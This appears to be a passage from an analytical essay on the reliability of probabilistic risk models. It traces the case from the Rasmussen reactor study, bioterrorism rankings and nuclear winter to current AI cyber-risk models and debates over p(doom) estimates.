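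Reactors had not run long enough for experience to supply a better figure. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record is good evidence against a rate much above one in 100 per reactor-year, because at that rate the chance of 300 reactor-years without a melt is only about one in twenty. Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower than that limit and depended on calculation to close the gap. One member of the group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a figure so far below the limit set by experience.

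### The NRC takes back the number

In January 1979 the commission accepted the group's findings. In a statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

The NRC still let staff use the methods to compare designs or to judge which accident sequences mattered most. Staff were not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, and anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty. From then on, the NRC would send out the study only with copies of the Lewis report and its own statement.

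The commission also told its staff to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study. Hendrie's papers identify no such decision, so they show that the commission was worried about over-reliance but not how much had occurred. Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act at the end of 1975, two months after the final report came out. The study had been meant to inform that choice, but the timing alone doesn't show that it changed any member's vote.

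Comparisons held up when absolute numbers didn't because many errors affect both sides of a comparison. If an analyst overestimates the reliability of every valve in a plant by the same factor, the estimate of total risk may be far too low, but the ranking of two pipe layouts that use the same valves could still be right. Comparisons can fail when an error affects one design more than the other. For example, an analyst who ignores fire will wrongly rate two otherwise identical designs as equal if one of them runs all its cables through a single room.

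### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours. Engineers later found that about half the core had melted.

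Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, though it hadn't predicted this particular accident. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out this finding six months before the accident, and complained that the NRC gave those dangers too little weight in both its research and its regulation. The President's Commission also found afterwards that the NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

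So the agency put too much trust in the total it had advertised, which was the weakest part of the study, and neglected the ranking of dangers, which was one of the strongest. A general warning against relying on risk models would have helped with only the first mistake, and might have made the second worse.

Three Mile Island was some evidence that the study's headline figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too low. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 300 reactor-years is about 1.5 percent. At one in 4,000, the top of the range in the executive summary, it is about 7 percent. The accident was stronger evidence against the claim by Science Applications that the study had exaggerated the risk, if that claim applied to core melts. The small number of casualties fitted the team's expectation that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. But a single accident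 can't establish how often melts happen or how much harm they usually do.

### Probabilities return to regulation

Thomas Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the 1979 statement had "a chilling effect on the staff". Wellock describes probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for this kind of analysis, as dead until Three Mile Island revived it. That overstates it a little, because the 1979 statement also supported wider use of the method in regulation. The public embarrassment of a large project may have discouraged the staff more than what the commission wrote.

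Official inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, called it important to licensing reviews, new designs and the choice of what to inspect. Wellock thinks it helped that nobody still needed the method to prove that reactors were the safest technology. Engineers could use it to look for weak points, and the original study had already shown that this worked. According to Lewis and colleagues, the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor had turned out to be a problem with a check valve, which operators had fixed by 1978.

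In the 1980s, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office found in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the NRC was relying more and more on such assessments to supplement its traditional methods. The agency also changed how it handled reviewers. When it revised Rasmussen's work at the end of the decade, it set up a formal committee of American and foreign experts to examine the new study, because it considered the study's credibility critical to policy on severe accidents.

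In 1991 the NRC created a working group to deal with complaints from its own advisory committee that staff used probabilistic risk assessment inconsistently. The resulting review, NRC (1994), called for better guidance and training. The commission then adopted a formal policy in the NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) describes the policy as a commitment to use the method more, but only as far as the data and the state of the art allow, and alongside the older rules. By 2021 the commission had not revised the policy.

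Some critics never accepted the method's return. Environmental groups complained that a 1980s draft policy on severe accidents relied on it too heavily, and the NRC revised the policy partly in response. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the agency of letting plants cut their safety margins based on incomplete and inaccurate calculations. This is the over-reliance that Lewis warned about, but it is less visible. A plant owner who gets permission to test a pump less often doesn't publicize the calculation behind it, so an error may go unnoticed for longer.

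The study did little to draw attention to reactor safety, since people were already worried about reactors and the AEC had hoped to calm them. It did help gain acceptance for the use of probabilities in regulation, and that acceptance lasted even after the study's most famous number was discredited.

### Ranking biological weapons

The US Department of Homeland Security used a similar method to assess the risk of bioterrorism, a problem for which it was much less suitable. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide spending on research and preparedness. The department completed its first assessment in 2006.

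The assessment covered 28 biological agents, including anthrax. An event tree divided each possible attack into more than a dozen steps, including a group's decision to attack, its choice of target and agent, and the agent's production, transport and release. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, and other models estimated how many people would fall ill and die. The department could then rank the agents by risk and decide, for example, which vaccines to buy first.

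In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment told the department not to base decisions on it until the faults were corrected. The committee's central objection, which Downes and Hobbs later borrowed, was that an opponent's choices shouldn't be inputs. The objection matters more for a ranking of weapons than for a rough total, because stockpiling a vaccine against the top-ranked agent can put the whole list out of date. The committee wanted the department to use methods such as decision trees and game theory, in which the attacker responds to the defence.

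The committee also objected that the department presented each agent's risk to officials as a share of the total. Suppose three agents would cause an average of 500, 300 and 200 deaths a year. Their shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. If a new hospital programme halves the deaths from all three, the shares stay the same, and an official who sees only the shares can't tell that the programme saves an average of 500 lives a year. Officials also couldn't use the shares to decide whether bioterrorism deserved more money than influenza.

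The committee's other recommendations resembled those of the Lewis group. It asked for a simpler model, documentation that would let outsiders reproduce the results, and an independent panel of senior experts to oversee the repairs.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Barry Ezell and colleagues, disputed the verdict, arguing that event trees still had a place because the analysis of terrorism was too new for any single method to be enough. The argument has merit, since game theory also requires guesses about what attackers want and know. But the paper defended event trees as one tool among several, whereas the department had been using one to produce a ranking.

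The department continued the assessment, issuing new editions in 2008 and 2010, and extended the approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders can't easily judge how thoroughly it rebuilt the treatment of attackers, because the assessments aren't public. Secrecy is reasonable for a document that ranks ways of killing people, but it prevents the kind of scrutiny that exposed the errors in Rasmussen's study.

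The anthrax letters, not the model, made bioterrorism a serious subject, and the president had ordered the assessment before the model existed. Criticism of the model didn't end the government's interest in the danger. It is less clear whether officials trusted the rankings too much before 2008. The committee's warning implies that it thought they might have, but the public record doesn't list any purchases that a better model would have changed.

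### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter better supports the idea that a model can create a subject. Before the 1980s, most studies of nuclear war dealt with blast, fire and radiation. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning forests and cities would fill the air with smoke. In their 1983 *Science* paper *Nuclear Winter*, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how the smoke might affect the climate.

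Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column over land, with no seasons and no winds to carry heat in from the oceans. It predicted that a war of several thousand megatons would cut sunlight to a few percent of normal and lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. The results also suggested that 100 megatons dropped on cities could be enough to cause freezing weather. The five scientists acknowledged that the oceans would soften the cold, especially near coasts.

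Sagan presented the results to the public in a magazine delivered with Sunday newspapers before they appeared in *Science*. He then used them in *Foreign Affairs* to argue that a war could set off a climatic catastrophe above a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, and that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it. The threshold depended on which targets burned and how much smoke they produced, both of which were assumptions in the model.

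The Pentagon paid for a National Research Council study of nuclear winter, and Congress required the Defense Department to report on it. In its 1985 report, the department accepted that the effect was possible but said that the uncertainties were very large. It drew no new conclusion about the size of the arsenal, and argued that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. The model led officials to treat nuclear winter as a legitimate question, but the modellers' own conclusions gained no authority over policy. This is close to what Downes and Hobbs hoped for from models, although Sagan plainly wanted more.

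The National Research Council study, also from 1985, used a central estimate of 180 million tonnes of smoke and gave a plausible range of 20 to 650 million tonnes. The committee found a clear possibility of severe effects but declined to be more precise.

Better climate models then reduced the predicted cold. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included winds, oceans and the removal of some smoke by rain. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986) they reported summer cooling of very roughly 10 to 15°C over land in the middle latitudes. They rejected the idea of a sharp threshold and thought human extinction from the cold extremely unlikely. But they considered the climatic effects serious, because a drop of a few degrees in the growing season can ruin a harvest. Many people remembered only the phrase "nuclear autumn" and took it to mean that the danger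 had gone away.

Sagan lost more credibility in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait. He had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disturb the climate across much of Asia. Most of it stayed low, and rain soon removed it. Smoke from burning cities might behave differently, but the oil fires were the closest the nuclear winter theory had come to a public test.

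### How much soot, and how high?

Interest declined in the 1990s, probably as much because the Cold War had ended as because the results had been revised. It revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, would put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by more than 1°C for several years.

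Climate modellers largely agree about what would follow if that much soot reached the stratosphere, because no rain falls there to wash it out. The dispute is over whether that much would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire from a single bomb in detail and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the team had chosen an area with too little fuel for a firestorm to form. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got either result, depending on how much fuel it assumed per square metre of city.

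The amount of soot that matters is the product of several uncertain quantities:

fuel in the target area × share that burns × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

If each of the four quantities could be half or double its best guess, the lowest combined estimate is a sixteenth of the central one and the highest is sixteen times as large. The extremes differ by a factor of 256, even though each individual guess looks reasonable. A better climate model would not narrow this range, because all four quantities are set before the model runs.

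Congress asked the US National Academies for a new assessment, which appeared as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee examined each step from the choice of weapons and targets, through fire, smoke and climate, to farming and society. It reviewed existing work instead of producing a new headline figure, found large gaps in knowledge across these steps, and recommended better data on what would burn and organised comparisons between models. After more than forty years, the official position is still that the effect could be severe but nobody can say with confidence how severe.

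The question has become much more specific since 1983, when critics could object to the whole idea. The two sides can now name the assumption that divides them, and researchers could learn something about it by surveying buildings and burning test materials.

### Errors in the model and misuse of the summary

The problems with the three models had different sources. Rasmussen's team made mistakes in its calculations, but a summary and a press release did more public damage by presenting the total as far more certain than it was. A better summary could have prevented much of that damage without any change to the fault trees. The bioterrorism assessment modeled attackers poorly, so even an honest summary wouldn't have made its ranking a sound basis for buying vaccines. Expressing the results as shares made the problem worse, but removing the shares wouldn't have fixed the model.

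The first nuclear winter model had known simplifications, most of which the modellers disclosed. Leaving out winds and seasons was a reasonable way to start, and later modellers added them. Sagan's threshold was closer to a misuse of the output, since he turned a result that depended heavily on assumed targets into a limit on arsenals. Unlike those who misused the reactor study, Sagan was one of the modellers, so a rule that only a model's builders should interpret it would not have stopped him.

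The people who corrected these models did more than read the caveats. After pressure from a congressman, the NRC paid seven people to spend a year reviewing the reactor study. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment had access to material that ordinary critics couldn't see. Rival scientists were able to build their own nuclear winter models because the physics was public and governments were willing to pay for the work. Bunn's model has had no comparable scrutiny, and the likely error in his counterterrorism example has been in print since 2006.

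Correction did less damage to the fields than one might fear. Reactor regulators took up risk assessment more widely after the NRC disowned the number that had made it famous, and the government went on assessing bioterrorism. The damage was greatest for nuclear winter, whose supporters had tied the subject to a dramatic prediction and a particular policy. When the prediction softened, opponents could treat the whole subject as discredited. Reactor engineers still had a use for risk assessment because it helped them find faulty valves.

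These cases don't prove that a field can always survive a public correction. Reactor risk assessment regained support because an accident happened within weeks of the correction, and the anthrax letters had already made bioterrorism a government priority, whatever a review committee concluded. Researchers would have much less protection if the danger they studied had produced no accidents and their models had no practical use. Nuclear terrorism is partly in that position. The routes to a bomb in Bunn's model can still help officials think about which sites to guard, but guards can never confirm that the model led to a fault being found and fixed, as engineers can with a valve.

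## Is the same argument being made about AI risk models?

Researchers who build AI risk models defend them much as Downes and Hobbs defended Bunn's, and cite reactor safety as a precedent. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how much AI could add to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They expect many of their numbers to be wrong, but argue that publishing them lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

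Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risk. They object to how AI companies usually handle dangerous capabilities. A company tests what a new system can do and adds safeguards if a result is above some threshold. Without an estimate of the harm, which nobody has made, it is impossible to say how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

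Nuclear regulators withdrew their support for the reactor study's total but kept its methods, and later set a benchmark for comparing results of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers suggest a similar approach for AI, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a level of risk that society had agreed to tolerate.

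The precedent from reactor safety is weaker than it seems, because criminals adapt to new defences and reactor parts don't. The AI systems criminals use also change within months. But cyberattacks are common, so researchers could check a model of them against a few years of incidents, which they can't do with Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism.

### From a test score to a ransom payment

Murray and colleagues worked out one scenario most fully. A criminal group of about ten people, with about $1 million to spend, attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. It breaks in through a flaw in a public website or device, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average. The model calculates

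annual damage = number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of several steps. The baseline, which assumes that AI gives attackers no real help, includes a 60 percent chance of getting in, 50 percent of running malicious code, 70 percent of gaining an administrator's powers, 65 percent of moving to other machines and 80 percent of encrypting the data. Together these give

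0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.11

so about one attempt in nine gets through these five steps. The researchers took the baseline from police, company and press reports, and had a cybersecurity expert review it.

To add AI to the risk model, the researchers used two sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the problems by difficulty, then asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system that could solve a given problem and every easier one. The experts estimated how many groups would attack and how often each step would succeed.

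The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The group then discussed the answers online, and everyone estimated again. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to supply up to 50 sets of figures per round. Some mistakes remained. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

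A computer then drew values from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times across all the experts. Using one expert at a time matters because an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack, and mixing different experts' answers would hide that connection.

The process was too slow to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the researchers instead asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

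### What came out

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that could solve every problem in both test sets raised it further.

In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities given by human and simulated experts differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. This can happen because the inputs are multiplied, so two inputs that are each 70 percent lower make the total 91 percent lower.

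This is a serious problem for the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. It also affects comparisons between inputs, which Murray and colleagues consider more useful than the totals. If simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities, AI will seem to help criminals mainly by improving their attacks, even if its larger effect is to bring in more criminals.

AI appeared to reduce the danger in the remaining two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers found another cause for the apparent reduction: the ranges were often much narrower than the baseline's.

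For quantities, the model calculates the average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline's best guess for the damage from an attack is $100,000, with a range from $20,000 to $1 million and an average of about $237,000. A simulated expert who thinks AI will make attacks worse might give a best guess of $120,000, with a range from $50,000 to $200,000. The best guess has gone up by a fifth, but the average has fallen to about $122,000. An official who saw only the final chart could conclude that AI had halved the damage.

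Murray and colleagues report this effect themselves, in a long discussion of the model's weaknesses. Victims and criminals rarely publish data on failed attacks. The experts may have given too little weight to rare disasters. The researchers also assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on an AI system and that defenders don't improve. For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

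### The case against extinction estimates

A more heated dispute concerns the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which people in the field call "p(doom)". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give such figures no weight. They don't object to researchers forecasting extinction as an academic activity. Like Downes and Hobbs, they accept that the subject is legitimate but deny that its numbers have authority.

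Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could defend an estimate, beginning with past cases. For extinction by AI, people have suggested looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build an AI system far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it.

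A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

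That leaves personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records on other questions, tried to persuade one another. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 were still far apart at the end.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
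|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One reports it exactly, but the other never goes below 1 percent, and so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better.

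That number applies when the forecasters answer different questions, so that luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 are enough. It is therefore hard, but possible, to detect exaggeration of rare dangers. A better objection is that skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures may not carry over to forecasting extinction by AI.

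### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument that would apply even if a forecaster happened to be right. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. But a government that limits people's freedom has to give reasons, and a number that nobody can explain is not a reason. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone may download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from such models would be harmed by the ban, and could fairly ask for the reasons behind it.

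Governments often act on expert judgement that most citizens can't check, but usually either other experts can check it or events eventually show whether it was good. Neither safeguard works well for judgements about the risk of extinction.

The argument is less convincing when Narayanan and Kapoor turn to policy. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to make the case in a later essay. This claim is also about an unprecedented event, and it seems to have the same lack of cases and theory behind it. They could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may justify not restricting AI development, but it doesn't show that this would be safer.

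### What forecasters reply

Forecasters have answered that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but one reader may take "negligible" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a billion.

Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal a contradiction. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid at one in 100. They also say that such an attack would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction to one in 1,000. These answers can't all be right, because they imply a one in 100,000 chance of the attack followed by extinction, which is ten times the figure they gave for extinction by any route.

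Another reply is that changes in a forecast are informative. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some commentators had still been writing that it wouldn't.

This is a good defence of forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasts of AI's progress and its effects on the economy, because people can check them. The people forecasting the invasion could also follow the news from week to week and soon learned whether they were right, which people forecasting extinction can't do.

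The two sides could still agree on a lot of useful work. Forecasters could estimate the chance of events that might come before a catastrophe, such as the attack on the power grid, and say in advance how each event would change their view. Others could score those estimates, though not any estimate of the final step to extinction.

In the later paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking for more than one number. Lohn gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six (which Lohn calls "Belief") and at most four in six ("Plausibility"). Lohn attributes the gap between the two to ignorance. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the chance at one in three.

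Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction at 25 percent, 250 times the figure from a group of sceptics. Someone could arrive at 25 percent because they think three-quarters of the evidence points to safety, whether they have strong evidence or almost none. An official should treat these two people differently but can't tell them apart from the figure alone.

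The method would help an official see how little evidence supports a number. But it wouldn't add any evidence, and it would require experts to judge how much they don't know, which they may do no better than they judge the risk.

### Better inputs to an untested structure

Critics within the field complain instead that people who model AI risk put great effort into improving the inputs, through surveys and expert panels, and very little into asking whether the model has the right parts. Doubt about whether a model has the right parts is called structural uncertainty.

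Much of the criticism concerns a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which divides the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected in 2022 that one could just as well assume catastrophe is the default and list what has to go right to prevent it.

People who are unsure tend to give answers near 50 percent, so the result depends on which list of conditions they are given. If six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and each has an even chance, the probability of catastrophe is one in 64, or about 1.6 percent. If six things must all go right to prevent one, the same even chances make it 98.4 percent. Somebody with perfect knowledge would get the same result from both lists, but nobody has perfect knowledge, and surveying more people about one list can't correct for the effect of choosing it.

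Carlsmith's model also leaves out timing. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe unless researchers first find a dependable way to control it, and they have a one-in-three chance of finding it in time, the risk is 6.7 percent. An analyst has to find out what the experts assumed before making this adjustment, because some may already have allowed for such a discovery in their 10 percent estimate.

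A model can also miss whole routes to disaster. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list every way the most advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the list is incomplete. It recommends that analysts systematically invent plausible disasters before estimating the likelihood and cost of each. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes an online tree of AI dangers in which readers enter their own probabilities and see which assumptions affect the total most. The tree helps explain why two people disagree, but changing the probabilities won't reveal dangers that it leaves out.

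The cyberattack model has structural problems too. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance that each step succeeds given success at the step just before it, and argue that this is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. That is true if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones. But they also say that their steps needn't follow the order of a real attack, and in that case the calculation can give the wrong answer.

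Their assumption that defenders won't adapt probably matters more. If AI leads to 50 percent more attacks, and defenders use AI to cut the success rate by a third, the damage stays the same, but the model would estimate a 50 percent increase in damage. The researchers defend the assumption by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a poor basis for estimating what much more capable systems will do.

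### Official requirements and actual decisions

According to Touzet and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI explicitly calls on signatories to model large-scale risks. They define risk modelling as describing the steps that lead to harm and estimating how likely and severe the harm is. They accept that some estimates will be in words or broad categories, so a model need not include a calculated probability. Their example is the British government's National Risk Register, which places dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

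In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence mainly to organise the discussion. It notes that the terms can overlap when applied to AI. Failing to supervise a powerful system properly is a vulnerability, but the system may then become a threat itself. This is a more extreme version of the problem Cox found in the same formula. FAS recommends policies that would be useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

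None of these works identifies a government or AI company decision based on a modelled probability of harm. The company safeguards that Murray and colleagues describe depend on what a system can do in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't name a law that resulted from high estimates of extinction risk, though they say campaigners use such estimates to argue for restrictions.

Personal estimates of AI risk circulate widely. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15 percent, which she considered optimistic. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an investment strategist who told CNBC that AI was as likely as not to destroy humanity by mid-century, and suggests that viewers would take this for a measured likelihood. Neither example shows that anyone acted on the estimate.

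If a regulator adopted the proposal by Touzet and colleagues, modelled probabilities would help decide which systems a company could sell. The company would have a strong financial reason to prefer low estimates as inputs. An auditor at a nuclear plant can check how often a pump has failed, but an auditor of an AI risk model might have only the opinions of nine experts to check, or those of five experts simulated by one language model.

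## Should analysts refuse to put probabilities on unprecedented dangers?

In their essay on nuclear terrorism, Downes and Hobbs advise officials, at least, to leave numerical estimates of likelihood out of their deliberations, and to use models to structure their thinking and find questions that need research.

Downes and Hobbs accept some probabilities that depend on judgement. They agree that doctors can usefully estimate the chance that a spot on a patient's lung is cancerous, and that analysts can learn a lot from records of conventional terrorism, such as one database of about 30,000 attacks. Their advice applies to virtual risks, for which they think no expert can know enough to give a meaningful figure. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of estimates of human extinction by AI.

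### The case for leaving numbers out

Even people with exceptional knowledge of a danger can disagree widely about its probability. President John F. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, managed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 together. Scouras reports that Kennedy put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even, while Bundy, looking back after 26 years, put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in 100. The Soviets going to war isn't quite the same as nuclear war, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of at least thirtyfold. When they made their estimates, neither man knew that a Soviet submarine commander had reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

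Scouras also noticed that experts' unaided estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack tend to be either 1 percent or 50 percent. The experts may have only a coarse sense of the danger and be translating "unlikely" or "could go either way" into numbers. If so, an official who gives weight to the difference between 40 and 50 percent is relying on precision the experts never had.

Rowe and Beard (2018) warn in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that a wrong figure can also do more harm than none. If a government wrongly concluded from a model that terrorists had a one-in-a-million chance of stealing uranium, and dismissed half its guards, a theft would become more likely and the estimate even less accurate. An exaggerated estimate can also become wrong, because it may prompt precautions that prevent the theft.

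### The case for stating them

Officials who refuse to write down a probability still have to decide how many guards to pay for. Friedman argues in *War and Chance* (2019) that foreign policy decisions depend on judgements of probability whether or not anyone states them, and that stated judgements are easier to examine. Kocher points out that experts who advise on policy are usually in much the same position as those who estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism, though policy advisers tend to have more data on outcomes. If experts kept quiet whenever they were uncertain, officials would get very little advice.

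The argument that every budget implies a probability is partly right. A government that turns down a cheap and effective programme is acting as if the danger were very unlikely. But it may also doubt that the programme would work, or be legally required to spend the money elsewhere. Even if neither is true, its decision shows only that it thinks the probability is below some level.

Vague words also protect forecasters from correction. If an expert called a nuclear attack "a serious possibility" in 2005, no later event could prove the expert wrong. Someone who gives percentages for many events builds a record that others can score. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which Congress ordered, accepts this advantage but questions whether there have been enough nuclear events for such a record to be useful.

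One way around the problem is to test experts on related questions with known answers. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to the experts who do best on such questions, and often none to some others. A United Nations commission accepted it as a basis for working out what Iraq owed Kuwait for the oil fires. The National Academies committee warns, however, that people may make different kinds of mistakes about nuclear war, because they have strong feelings about it and no direct experience of its modern form.

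Forecasters could also predict steps toward an attack. The last well-documented seizure of stolen highly enriched uranium was in Moldova in 2011 and involved a few tens of grams. Anyone who predicted then that there would be no more such seizures for a decade would have scored well. But the National Academies committee points out that the quiet decade could mean that terrorists can no longer get bomb material, or that enough for a bomb is missing and hasn't been found. The forecaster's score wouldn't help an official decide which explanation is right.

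Probabilities can also correct for the pull of a vivid story. Downes and Hobbs describe a group that buys bomb material through contacts in Eastern Europe, ships it to the Middle East along drug-smuggling routes, builds a device there and detonates it in a nearby capital. Such details tend to make a story more believable, even though each added detail lowers its probability. If each of four details has an even chance of being true when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is one in 16.

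Dividing a question into parts can have a similar effect. In an experiment that the National Academies committee describes, people estimated how many American deaths had unnatural causes. Their answers were about 70 percent higher when they estimated accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately and then added them up. A numerical model that builds its total from many routes may therefore produce too high a figure. But the effect is also a problem for Downes and Hobbs, because Bunn's four routes to a bomb could have made readers more worried even if he had given no probabilities.

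### What the National Academies concluded

The committee reviewed the available methods but did no risk analysis of its own. It concluded that a single figure for the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism "may have little or no policy relevance", because the uncertainties are so large. It particularly doubted that such a figure would help officials who are unwilling or unable to take those uncertainties into account.

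The committee was much more positive about narrower questions, which the National Academies says the US government routinely asks analysts to answer. The amount of evidence available to analysts varies greatly.

| Question | What analysts have to go on |
|---|---|
| Will a border detector pick up a given level of radiation? | Tests of the detector |
| How much damage would a nuclear explosion do immediately? | Physics, past weapon tests, Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
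| Does one nuclear site have better security than another? | Security assessments, exercises and computer models |
| Could terrorists turn stolen uranium into a working bomb? | Expert judgement, with no data on how often a group would succeed |
| How would an attack change a society over several years? | Loose comparisons with other disasters |

Even comparisons between sites can be wrong. Thieves may use a tactic that nobody thought of, and guards may be more alert during an inspection than on an ordinary night. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. The site had tried to save money by combining a new alarm system with the old one, and staff were getting about ten times as many false alarms as before. An analyst who had counted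 only fences and sensors would probably have rated the site's security highly.

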